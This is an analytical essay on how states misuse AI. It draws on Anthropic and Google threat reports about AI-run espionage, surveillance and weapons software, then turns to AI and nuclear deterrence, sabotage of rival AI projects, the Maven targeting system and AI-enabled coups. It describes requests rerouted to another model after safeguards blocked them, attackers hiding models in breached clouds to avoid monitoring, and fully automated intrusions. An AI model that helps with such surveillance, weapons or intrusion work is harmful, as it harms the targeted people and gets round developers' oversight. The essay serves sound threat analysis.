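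Another operation tried to recruit informants in Syria to report on armed Uyghur groups. The operator knew no Arabic, so Claude translated the conversations and advised on how to win people over. The operation also picked out people with relatives in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China, a connection that only the Chinese authorities could use to threaten them. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for state security rather than an official.

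In Iran, two linked units used 16 Claude accounts. Anthropic has high confidence that the units belonged to the country's paramilitary and domestic security forces. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year, though it may have profiled many of them without AI. It had Claude analyse more than 155,000 tweets and identify 39 opposition accounts to watch. The other unit used Claude to build surveillance software, including a tool disguised as a prayer-times app.

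Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*) that AI was making surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. The cases support his claim, since most of the targets belong to groups that these governments have persecuted for years. But Anthropic's tests on invented protest movements suggested that lower costs can still widen surveillance, for example from a movement's leaders to its ordinary members.

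### Weapons software and dangerous biology

Anthropic reported six weapons cases: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four of them, people used Claude to write software or specifications for weapons:

- **Yemen.** A team in the north of the country worked on software to guide a rocket and longer-range missiles. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong.
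- **China, air defences.** A military researcher built software for planning how to jam radar and suppress air defences. Halfway through, the researcher changed its standard scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.
- **China, naval defence.** A user, probably at an arms manufacturer, drafted a specification for a system to intercept torpedoes and a proposal of more than 200 pages, meant for the Chinese navy.
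- **Russia.** A small freelance team developed software for a swarm of attack drones that could select human targets and strike without anyone's approval. It tested the swarm in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards.

The other Russian case involved buying restricted goods through third countries, probably for government and defence customers. In the remaining Chinese case, a user collected public information about American microwave weapons for senior officials. An Iran-linked user compiled handbooks on the positions of US naval forces from public sources. *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026) put this case at the top of a list of the most alarming cases.

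The people behind the weapons software already had the expertise and equipment, so AI mainly reduced the number of engineers and the time they needed, which fits the multiplier model. Anthropic has no evidence that the Yemeni team put a working weapon into service. It also does not attribute every case to a state. It considers the Russian drone team freelancers, and it could not verify their claim that the defence ministry had funded them.

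Some of this work may not be misuse as defined here, because misuse requires deliberate harm. A system that intercepts torpedoes protects a ship's crew, and arms manufacturers in many countries develop such systems. Using Claude for the work broke Anthropic's rules, but that alone does not make it misuse in this sense. The drone swarm and the plans for Taiwan are more worrying because their purpose was to attack.

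Biological research is even harder to classify. Anthropic described five projects with possible military uses, without naming the countries. One was a proposal for research at a military institute that would alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could make it spread more easily or evade immunity. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the requests, and the developers of the service the scientists were using then rerouted such requests to another company's model.

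The same research could help scientists develop vaccines, and Anthropic does not claim that anyone involved meant harm. Secrecy makes intentions hard to judge even from inside a programme. Many scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Anthropic also found about 35 research projects in 30 days of use by institutions connected with adversarial states. Most were ordinary civilian science, so a link to a hostile government is weak evidence of a weapons programme.

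### Google's reports on automated attacks

Google's reports show the same trend. According to the February 2026 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, AI was making hackers more productive at the end of 2025. In May, Google reported that groups linked to China and North Korea were very interested in using AI to find flaws in software.

By September, some groups had built systems that could carry out large parts of a break-in with less human involvement (International Business Times, *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach*, 2026). Both intelligence agencies and criminals were doing this, according to National CIO Review's *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks*. One China-linked group installed open-weight models on its victims' cloud computers. This gave the group free computing power and made it harder for outsiders to monitor (Ticong, *Google Finds Chinese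 Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*, 2026).

A financially motivated attacker who was not working for a state used a group of AI agents to compromise thousands of login credentials in under six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026).

In November, Google reported what it believes is the first cyberattack that AI carried out with no person involved at any stage. The attackers seem to have targeted French media, entertainment and education websites. Google named neither a group nor a state (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Its only evidence of who the attackers were was Russian comments in the code, and many people outside the Russian government write Russian.

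Google also found attackers using freely available hacking systems against an American aerospace organisation, and a China-linked group building an automated system, probably for espionage. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Chinese and North Korean hackers were using AI to study stolen information and pose as recruiters.

The automated tools were fast but left obvious traces. Those traces matter less to criminals, who can steal data and leave within a few hours, than to intelligence agencies that want to read a ministry's email for years, so full automation may suit criminals first.

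Attacks that use previously unknown flaws have become more common. Google counted 22 such flaws in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The increase is consistent with AI helping attackers find flaws, but the count doesn't show how many of the flaws AI found or how many of the attackers worked for states.

The table compares the main cases. "Reported effect" means what the developer said had happened, which is sometimes only the size of the attempt.

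| Date | Developer | State | Purpose | Role of AI | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | Microsoft and OpenAI | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | Support for hacking | Research, translation, short programs | Little beyond other tools |
| Nov 2025 | Anthropic | China | Espionage | 80–90% of tactical work | About 30 targets, a handful breached |
| Sep 2026 | Anthropic | Russia | Espionage | Every stage, with people choosing targets | More than 20 targets, email taken from at least 8 |
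| Sep 2026 | Anthropic | Mali | Mass surveillance | Main engineer | System in use, built for 25 million SIM cards |
| Sep 2026 | Anthropic | China | Watching religious groups | Analyst | Thousands of investigations a month |
| Sep 2026 | Anthropic | Iran | Domestic surveillance | Analyst and engineer | 39 opposition accounts selected |
| Sep 2026 | Anthropic | China | Planning attacks on air defences | Software engineer | 12 versions, no known use |
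| Sep 2026 | Anthropic | None named (Yemen) | Guided missiles | Software engineer | One test, apparently failed |
| Nov 2026 | Google, in Otto | None named (Russian speakers) | Breaking into websites | Whole attack | Number of victims not given |

### From assistance to execution

State hackers who asked chatbots for translations in 2024 now direct groups of AI agents that break into networks, while the hackers mostly choose targets and review results. Two companies with different models and customers have reported this change, so one company's methods or publicity are unlikely to explain it.

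However, greater AI autonomy doesn't always mean more harm. Anthropic notes that people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Automation lets attackers hit more targets at lower cost, but what they steal is often worth no more than before. None of the hacking in Anthropic's September report relied on a kind of attack new to defenders.

The trend is also only indirect evidence that state misuse grows with AI capability. Models improved greatly between 2024 and 2026, but far more people also began using them and companies got better at catching misuse. Anthropic added conventional weapons as a category only after its November 2025 report, so a rise in reported weapons cases partly reflects what the company was looking for. Nobody has published the total number of state users or the share that developers catch, so the reports can't show how fast state misuse is growing.

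Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, all the misuse that Anthropic found involved models less powerful than its best ones, Fable and Mythos. One possible reason is that the best models have stronger safeguards. For example, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals could get help only from some of the company's weakest models, because safeguards blocked the work on stronger ones. Another possibility is that less powerful models were good enough, since tasks such as writing daily reports on dissidents don't require the best AI.

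### Whether the gap between states and small groups is closing

Anthropic concludes that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it. Investigators used to assume that a large campaign with custom tools needed a government's money and staff. Anthropic now thinks that states and smaller groups differ mainly in their intentions. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) draws a similar conclusion from Google's September findings.

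In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist working alone with Claude ran a hacking campaign that would recently have required a team. The activist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The year before, GTG-1002 had a government's support but broke into only a handful of about 30 targets. However, models were better in 2026, and the activist's targets were easier, since a party's website is usually less secure than a large technology company's network.

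These reports may also make states look weaker than they are. An intelligence agency with excellent hackers has little reason to reveal its best methods to an American company. Anthropic catches only the state hackers who chose to use Claude, so the comparison is between small groups and the part of a state's work that it is willing to risk exposing.

The gap is much wider outside hacking. The activist also built a search engine for looking up supporters of a political movement, using tens of millions of records from earlier data leaks. That is a serious invasion of privacy by one person. But the Malian system draws on live calls and messages from an entire country, along with the national biometric register. AI could write the software for both, but only a government could order every phone network to connect to such a system.

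The same difference appears in propaganda, where anyone can use AI to produce articles but still needs a way to reach an audience. Of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's report, those that used state media reached the most real people. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic had its own radio station, which broadcast its stories every day and passed some to the national broadcaster. A French advertising company used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, but most of them attracted little attention.

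States can also do more with what they steal. The drone designs the Russian group stole are valuable to an army fighting drones in Ukraine. The activist could only publish the party records, and a criminal could only sell them or demand a ransom.

The evidence therefore suggests that the gap between states and other hackers is narrowing, and that states are increasingly misusing AI for surveillance. Both can be true because AI can replace a hacker's skill but not a government's access to data, broadcasters or weapons. The surveillance cases matter more for catastrophic risk than the hacking cases, since tools for watching a whole population could help a ruler stay in power, though how much they would help is a separate question.

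If a sophisticated attack no longer points to a state, governments may also find it harder to deter attacks. A state could pass off an operation as the work of criminals, or a criminal group could provoke a dispute between two countries that each suspect the other. This was a problem before AI, since hackers have long copied each other's tools, but it becomes more serious when almost anyone can run a campaign that looks like a government's.

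### What developers cannot see

Anthropic says the cases it reports are the most notable and novel it has found, rather than typical misuse. They are good evidence that such operations happen, but not of how common they are. Developers also can't see what an operation does outside their platforms. For example, Anthropic could not confirm whether the United Nations testimony that a user wrote for officials of the United Arab Emirates had any effect.

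Attribution often depends on users' mistakes. The Iranian propagandists hid their location but told Claude the names of the institutions they worked for. Investigators are less likely to identify a careful spy, so careless users are probably overrepresented among confidently attributed cases. Outside tips can correct some of this bias, as when investigators who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, led Anthropic to the Russian operation in the Central African Republic.

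The developers also have their own interests. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents the November findings alongside an advertisement for the company's AI security service. Anthropic accuses Chinese competitors of copying its models, and argues that the most powerful biological tools should be available only through programmes for trusted users, like those it and its competitors run. These interests are a reason to be careful with the developers' use of words such as "first" and "unprecedented". Admissions of failure are more believable because they embarrass the company. For example, Anthropic admits that Claude helped one Chinese security office over many sessions without its safeguards intervening.

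The largest gap in developers' reports is the use of models that no American developer supervises. Klein says some users move to open models when Anthropic's safeguards become too inconvenient. A government can also use models from its own country's companies, and American developers normally wouldn't know.

Anthropic got an accidental view of such use in 2026, when it found that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. One customer, probably connected with the Chinese military, was analysing footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in the city of Chengdu. Others were building a system for a Chinese police force that compared people's movements with police records. These customers thought they were using Chinese models. Since a few weeks of redirected requests contained such cases, the Chinese state probably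 uses Chinese models much more than the public reports suggest.

The reports also leave out most government use that developers permit. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so officials there break its rules by using it for any purpose. An American agency with a contract can use it to analyse intelligence or plan military operations without appearing in a report on misuse. The states named in the reports are mostly America's rivals, partly because of what those governments do and partly because of who is allowed to be a customer.

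## State weapons programmes and decisive military advantage

The weapons projects that AI developers have caught so far are small, but *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles* (Trevithick, 2026) describes them as a sign of what is coming. A much greater fear is that AI will give one state a decisive military advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on rivals without suffering unacceptable retaliation. If that is possible, state misuse could become far more dangerous at levels of AI capability where misuse by small groups may have levelled off.

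The idea of a decisive military advantage comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He called it a "decisive strategic advantage" and defined it as enough for complete world domination. He thought a superintelligent AI or the project that built it would be likely to gain one. The definition used here is broader, because a state could force its rivals to give up territory or allies without ruling the world.

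Whether a lead is decisive depends on what rivals have. According to EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that could have let a state conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The ability to destroy a rival isn't enough either. For decades, Russia and the United States have been able to destroy each other, yet neither can dictate to the other.

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, yet it didn't use them to dominate the Soviet Union. Its lead was limited, since it had fewer than a dozen bombs in 1946. American leaders also doubted that the public would accept a surprise attack, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom thinks that much of what holds people back would not restrain an AI system.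 Most people, for example, are too cautious to bet everything they own on a 50-50 chance of doubling it. When a state misuses AI, a person still decides whether to take the risk, so a lot depends on how cautious that person is.

### How AI could create such a lead

The most general route to decisive military advantage is faster weapons research. Amodei imagines a country with 100 million AI geniuses that assigns 10 million to weapons, 10 million to making drones, 10 million to intelligence, and so on. He thinks a country even three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

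That comparison is probably too strong. If AI delivered a century of progress in about a decade, as MacAskill expects, three years would bring roughly 30 years of ordinary progress, not five hundred. A military with a 30-year lead could still win most conventional battles. But MacAskill also expects slower progress wherever research needs lengthy or expensive experiments, and armies are slow to adopt new weapons. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) suggest in a study for the research organisation RAND that the American military might have to change important parts of how it operates to benefit from AI.

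A country that leads in AI research could use that lead to build more drones than its rivals. Amodei thinks AI could make one country's drones better than its rivals', quicker to produce and harder to jam. MacAskill says that building and running a drone swarm already costs much less than defending against one, which favours the attacker.

AI could also help a state break into its enemies' computers. Attackers and defenders with equally good AI might be fairly evenly matched, but Amodei worries that nobody could keep out a country with the world's best AI.

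None of this would decide a conflict with a rival that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea have a combined economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but have little ability to make North Korea give way on anything it really cares about. Whether an AI lead can be decisive therefore depends mainly on whether it can overcome nuclear deterrence, which discourages an attack by threatening retaliation. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons. A state could gain a decisive advantage over any other country without overcoming nuclear deterrence, unless a nuclear-armed ally was willing to protect that country.

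### What a disarming strike would take

By Pimpale's standard in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, an attacker must be able to disable every other state's nuclear forces at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. This means removing its rivals' "second strike", their ability to hit back after a nuclear attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who took part in the interview with Winter-Levy, describes three ways to do this: destroying all the weapons, cutting the networks that carry the launch order, or shooting down the remaining missiles.

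Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to destroy because they are hard to find. Radar barely works underwater, the noise of the sea drowns out their machinery, and they can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Submarines have collided because neither crew detected the other. AI might find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of surface wakes, and underwater drones could then follow them.

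Suppose that a country has ten submarines at sea, and that an attacker finds each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The attacker finds all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one survives is 65 per cent. If the probability of finding each one is 0.99, the chance that at least one survives falls to 10 per cent. In general, for *n* weapons and a probability *p* of finding each,

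chance that at least one survives = 1 − *p*ⁿ

Russia and China also have mobile launchers, which are trucks that carry nuclear missiles from one hiding place to another. The last column of the table adds 100 of these launchers to the ten submarines.

| Chance of finding each weapon | At least one of 10 submarines survives | At least one of 10 submarines and 100 launchers survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | over 99.9% |
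| 99% | 10% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% |

According to Winter-Levy, one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so even a single surviving submarine matters. The figures also overstate the attacker's success, because they count everything it finds as destroyed.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a new way of detecting submarines would probably work against most of them or hardly any. In the extreme case, a new sensor might have a 90 per cent chance of revealing all ten submarines and a 10 per cent chance of revealing none. The attacker still has a 90 per cent chance of finding any given submarine, but the chance that at least one survives drops from 65 to 10 per cent. If the sensor fails, however, all ten survive and can retaliate.

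The example also assumes that the attacker strikes every submarine at the same moment. If some explosions come minutes before others, the remaining crews may have time to launch. But the attacker can also wait for a day when it has found all ten submarines. If it searches afresh every day for a week, with a 35 per cent chance each day of finding all ten, it has about a 95 per cent chance of doing so at least once. To recognise that day, it would have to know how many submarines were at sea and be sure that none of its ten contacts was a decoy.

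Small nuclear powers are much more exposed. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines and may have only one submarine on patrol. An attacker that could find each submarine with probability 0.9 would have a good chance of disarming Britain but would still be far from able to disarm Russia.

Mobile launchers look easier for AI to find. Satellites already collect more images than analysts can study, and AI could search them for the launchers that China has paraded through Beijing. But the defender can respond cheaply, and without AI as good as the attacker's, for example by hanging netting over roads, building decoys and driving the launchers faster.

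Command networks are difficult to cut completely. The American network has more than 150 separate systems, and some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground. AI-assisted hacking is the most plausible threat to these networks, but an attacker can't test its software on the real network without seeming to start a war. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the captain opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed.

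Missile defence has to track objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound and hit them within half an hour. Winter-Levy cites an estimate of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but Russia and China have strong reasons to hide what their decoys look like.

### Whether deterrence will hold

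Amodei isn't sure that nuclear deterrence would hold against a state with powerful AI. He thinks the AI might find nuclear-armed submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. He also suggests that a state could take over another country through surveillance and propaganda, without there ever being a point when a nuclear response would make sense. Or a state with a drone army might attack because it guesses that its victim would accept defeat rather than start a nuclear war.

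The last possibility deserves the most attention because it requires no breakthrough in finding submarines. However, nuclear threats are most believable when a government's survival is at stake, as it would be if a drone army invaded. Gradual takeover is harder to rule out. Winter-Levy says states have had little success coercing nuclear-armed rivals through sanctions, hacking or propaganda, but those states didn't have the AI that Amodei has in mind.

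Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive, mainly because an attacker would need to be nearly certain that an operation it could never rehearse would succeed. A president who heard that AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons would have to risk the country on the AI being right. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also cite research by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

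Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, takes the opposite view. He argues that a disarming strike has always been possible in principle but far too expensive. In his view, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford dense networks of satellites to find submarines and launchers, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could also carry smaller warheads, so Pimpale thinks a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would weaken the taboo against nuclear weapons.

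His figures don't quite support this. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and AI cuts the cost of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000. That is a hundredfold fall, but he forecasts a tenfold one, which would only bring the interceptor down to the cost of the missile. His evidence for cheaper hardware comes from two rocket companies, where research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI made all of that free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. For a tenfold fall, AI would also have to cut production costs by two-thirds or more.

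The possible speed of AI progress is a better reason to doubt Winter-Levy and Lalwani's conclusion. They accept that it might not hold if AI went from below human level to far above it within months, because the attacker could then gain new abilities faster than its rivals could respond. The rivals might not even notice, since AI that gets more out of existing satellite images leaves no visible trace, unlike a million new sensors in the sea. Defences can also be slow to change. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines, on which work formally began in 2020 and is due to end in 2031. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that nuclear weapons protect a country without comparable AI only for a time.

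How much damage is "unacceptable" is also a political question. American governments have long thought that losing two cities is far better than losing 20, whereas many academics think that destroying 90 per cent of an enemy's weapons hardly helps, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the attacker. A government that takes the American view could be tempted by an attack that leaves a few enemy missiles intact, so a smaller advantage from AI might be enough to lead it to strike.

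Deterrence between the largest nuclear powers will therefore probably survive gradual progress in AI. It is less secure for countries with few nuclear weapons, and for any country whose rival's AI improves much faster than the country can adapt.

### The danger of trying

A state can cause a catastrophe by pursuing a decisive advantage, even if it never achieves one. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI able to locate submarines reliably could erode a country's confidence that it can retaliate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that even the impression that a rival has such AI could undermine deterrence. A worried government might build more warheads, give junior officers authority to launch, or prepare to fire as soon as its sensors report an attack. Each step protects its ability to retaliate but makes an accidental war more likely.

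Automation is another way to respond faster. According to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a few strategists think America may need an AI system that can order retaliation, because new weapons leave people so little time to decide. Most scholars consider this far too dangerous. Yet research cited in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) suggests that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because people have less control over them. A government could therefore see an advantage in reducing human control, even though that is what makes such a system most dangerous.

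Fear of losing could also lead to a preventive attack, meaning a war that a country starts now because it expects to be weaker later. MacAskill gives the example of a leading power that strikes its rivals before they can develop effective missile defences. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, find that uncertainty about advanced AI could make the pressure to attack especially strong, but that leaders may also hesitate to risk a war over a danger whose size and timing nobody knows.

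Beliefs about AI matter even if they turn out to be wrong. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) see a serious danger in an all-out race driven by the expectation that the first country to build human-level AI will gain an overwhelming and lasting lead. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that competition between the United States and China will intensify as human-level AI gets closer.

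If one country bombed another's data centres out of fear and started a war, the war would be neither misuse nor misalignment, so a simple comparison of the two would leave it out.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. They expect any state that sees a rival about to gain overwhelmingly powerful AI to try to stop it, first by hacking the project and, if that fails, perhaps by bombing its data centres. If every state knows this, the threat should deter them from seeking dominance. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War.

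The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while saboteurs under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would act before the rival's AI was ready. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) proposes one clear trigger for sabotage, AI that designs its own successors without human researchers. It argues that sabotage is feasible because large data centres are hard to hide, security at AI companies is lax, and few suppliers make the best chips.

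Critics have disputed almost every step. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states can't reliably observe each other's progress. Satellite photographs can show a data centre, but not whether its computers are being used to serve customers or design a new model. David Abecassis thinks the last stage might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months or years.

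*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) objects that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI programme may not deter anyone. A country loses its programme whether it gives in or refuses and is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage. This objection is strong if a sabotaged country loses nothing more than its programme. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow a determined rival by making it spend money on protection and avoid the riskiest methods.

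In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford also doubts that states could rely on sabotage the way they rely on nuclear retaliation. He and Oscar Delaney have questioned whether one country could get far enough ahead to dominate the others, since America and China are probably only months apart. If no country could, sabotage would risk a war to prevent something that wouldn't have happened anyway. But Hendrycks and Khoja think AI that improves itself could turn a lead of a few months into an insurmountable one.

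They also say that many of these objections apply to any race for superintelligence, with or without their proposal. That is partly fair, because states could attack each other's data centres whether or not anyone recommends it. But a government that announces what would make it attack may find it harder to back down.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller would also rely on resilience, so that a country could withstand a rival's success instead of having to prevent it. The choice between resilience and prevention depends largely on nuclear deterrence, because a country whose nuclear-armed submarines will survive whatever its rival invents has much less reason to bomb a data centre.

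### Biological and chemical programmes

Biological weapons are poorly suited to gaining a decisive advantage, because an epidemic on land would not stop submarines at sea from retaliating. They could still kill millions of people. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned their development and possession since 1975, but it has no inspectors, so accusations are hard to settle.

The US State Department judged in its 2024 report on arms control compliance that Russia and North Korea had offensive biological weapons programmes. It was less certain about China and Iran, but raised concerns about research there with possible military uses. Russia denies the charge and has accused the United States of supporting military biological laboratories in Ukraine. In 2022 the United Nations' disarmament chief told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programmes in Ukraine.

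Evidence about chemical weapons is better, because the treaty that bans them has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In 2023 its investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, against Ukrainian soldiers. Russia denies this too.

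AI would mainly help an established state programme develop new weapons or fill gaps in its staff's expertise, but it might also make the programme easier to hide. Outsiders learned how large the Soviet programme was mainly because a few of its scientists defected, including Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. A programme that needed only a few dozen scientists because it used AI would have fewer potential defectors.

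States have seldom used biological or chemical weapons, even when they had them. Japan spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War, but there are few other confirmed cases of biological warfare in modern times. Germs work too slowly to win a battle and may infect the attacker's own people. Chemical weapons act faster, but soldiers can protect themselves with masks and suits. Both kinds of weapon also bring international condemnation and add little to deterrence for a country that has nuclear weapons.

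Fear of retaliation also seems to matter. Germany and Britain both had large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War but didn't use them on each other's troops. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Iraq used it on Kurdish civilians in 1988, and Syria used it on rebel-held towns, all against people who couldn't retaliate with gas.

AI could weaken some of these restraints. If it helped a government vaccinate its own population in advance or hide its role in an outbreak, the government would have less to fear from launching a biological attack. The same advances in vaccines and detection could protect other countries, but only if they had prepared. AI would do less to change the military value of biological weapons, which is low for a country that wants to occupy territory or win quickly.

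### Maven and the war in Iran

Armies already use AI to choose what to attack. The American military's Maven system, built by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to help officers find targets. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

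That is one target every 86 seconds, but each approval may have taken much longer. Fifty officers sharing the work around the clock could have spent 72 minutes on each target, and planners may have chosen many of the targets before the war. The figure shows how fast the whole operation ran, but is weak evidence of how carefully people checked each strike.

One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek cites press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored, and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

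Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude model at the time. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human always makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The company that makes a model may therefore not know how an army has used it.

The public evidence doesn't settle how far AI was to blame. If an old database listed the school as a military building, officers working without AI could have made the same mistake. But speed can add to the harm even when AI is no less accurate than people. An army that picks the wrong target in 1% of strikes will make, on average, one such mistake in a day of 100 strikes and ten in a day of 1,000. It will also have less time to learn from the first mistake before making the others.

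### When military use becomes misuse

Soldiers in every war harm their enemies deliberately, so the definition of misuse, taken literally, would cover even a country's use of AI to defend itself against an invasion. The laws of war prohibit less, allowing attacks on military targets if commanders take care to spare civilians and don't accept civilian deaths out of proportion to the military gain.

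If the officers who attacked the school in Minab believed it was a military building, the strike was a mistake, perhaps a criminally careless one, but not misuse in this sense. It would have been misuse if they had known it was a school full of children. A harder case is a commander who knows that one in twenty targets on an AI's list is wrong and orders strikes on all 1,000. He doesn't want to hit the 50 wrong targets, but he knowingly accepts that he will. The more reliable his knowledge of the error rate, and the easier it would have been to check the list, the closer this comes to deliberate harm.

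Whether a military use of AI is misuse depends on the war's purpose as well as its conduct. A government that used AI to conquer a peaceful neighbour would be misusing it even if every strike hit a military target. But governments nearly always describe their wars as defensive, so people will disagree about which ones are.

Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way that doesn't make them more like their autocratic enemies. This rule works best for abuses at home, such as mass surveillance, but gives little guidance on whether a particular foreign war is justified. He also wants the world to treat some offensive uses of fully autonomous weapons as crimes against humanity.

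Amodei proposes that in the United States, courts and legislatures oversee autonomous weapons alongside commanders, perhaps through an off-switch that judges control, and that the law ban the use of these weapons against Americans. These rules are mainly meant to stop a government from using its forces against its own people. Judges could recognise an order to do that fairly easily, but they could hardly review 1,000 foreign targets in a day.

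## How AI could let a few people seize a government

A president who wants to turn the army on the legislature needs soldiers willing to do it, officials who will carry out his orders afterwards, and workers who will keep the economy running. Any of them can refuse. In 1973 the American attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon over the Watergate scandal. A third official did dismiss the prosecutor, but the outcry helped end Nixon's presidency within a year.

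In Forethought's April 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could do the work of the people whose support a coup normally requires, so that a few leaders, or even one, could seize a country without anyone else's consent. Whether this is plausible depends on what plotters get from their human supporters and how much of it AI could supply.

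### What plotters need from other people

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove the country's chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* reports that Powell and Thyne's data contain 245 removals between 1950 and 2024, or about three a year. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts from 1945 to early 2026, so slightly more than half of the attempts succeeded. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) finds that soldiers lead most coups and that senior officers are the largest group of leaders.

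Plotters seldom win by outfighting the rest of the army. Singh's *Seizing power* studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. It concluded that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person has a reason to do what others are doing, as Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains. Officers want to avoid both a civil war and ending up on the losing side, so one who dislikes the plotters may still join them if he thinks everyone else is about to.

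This is why plotters have so often seized the radio station and announced that they had already won. It also explains why a small force can be enough. Forethought cites Dahomey (now Benin), where 60 troops removed the president in 1967, and Ghana, where ten soldiers carried out the coup of 1981. In Moscow in 1991, by contrast, the generals who moved against Mikhail Gorbachev failed despite having far more force than their opponents. Boris Yeltsin's side convinced the army that soldiers were deserting the generals, who then called off their attack on the parliament.

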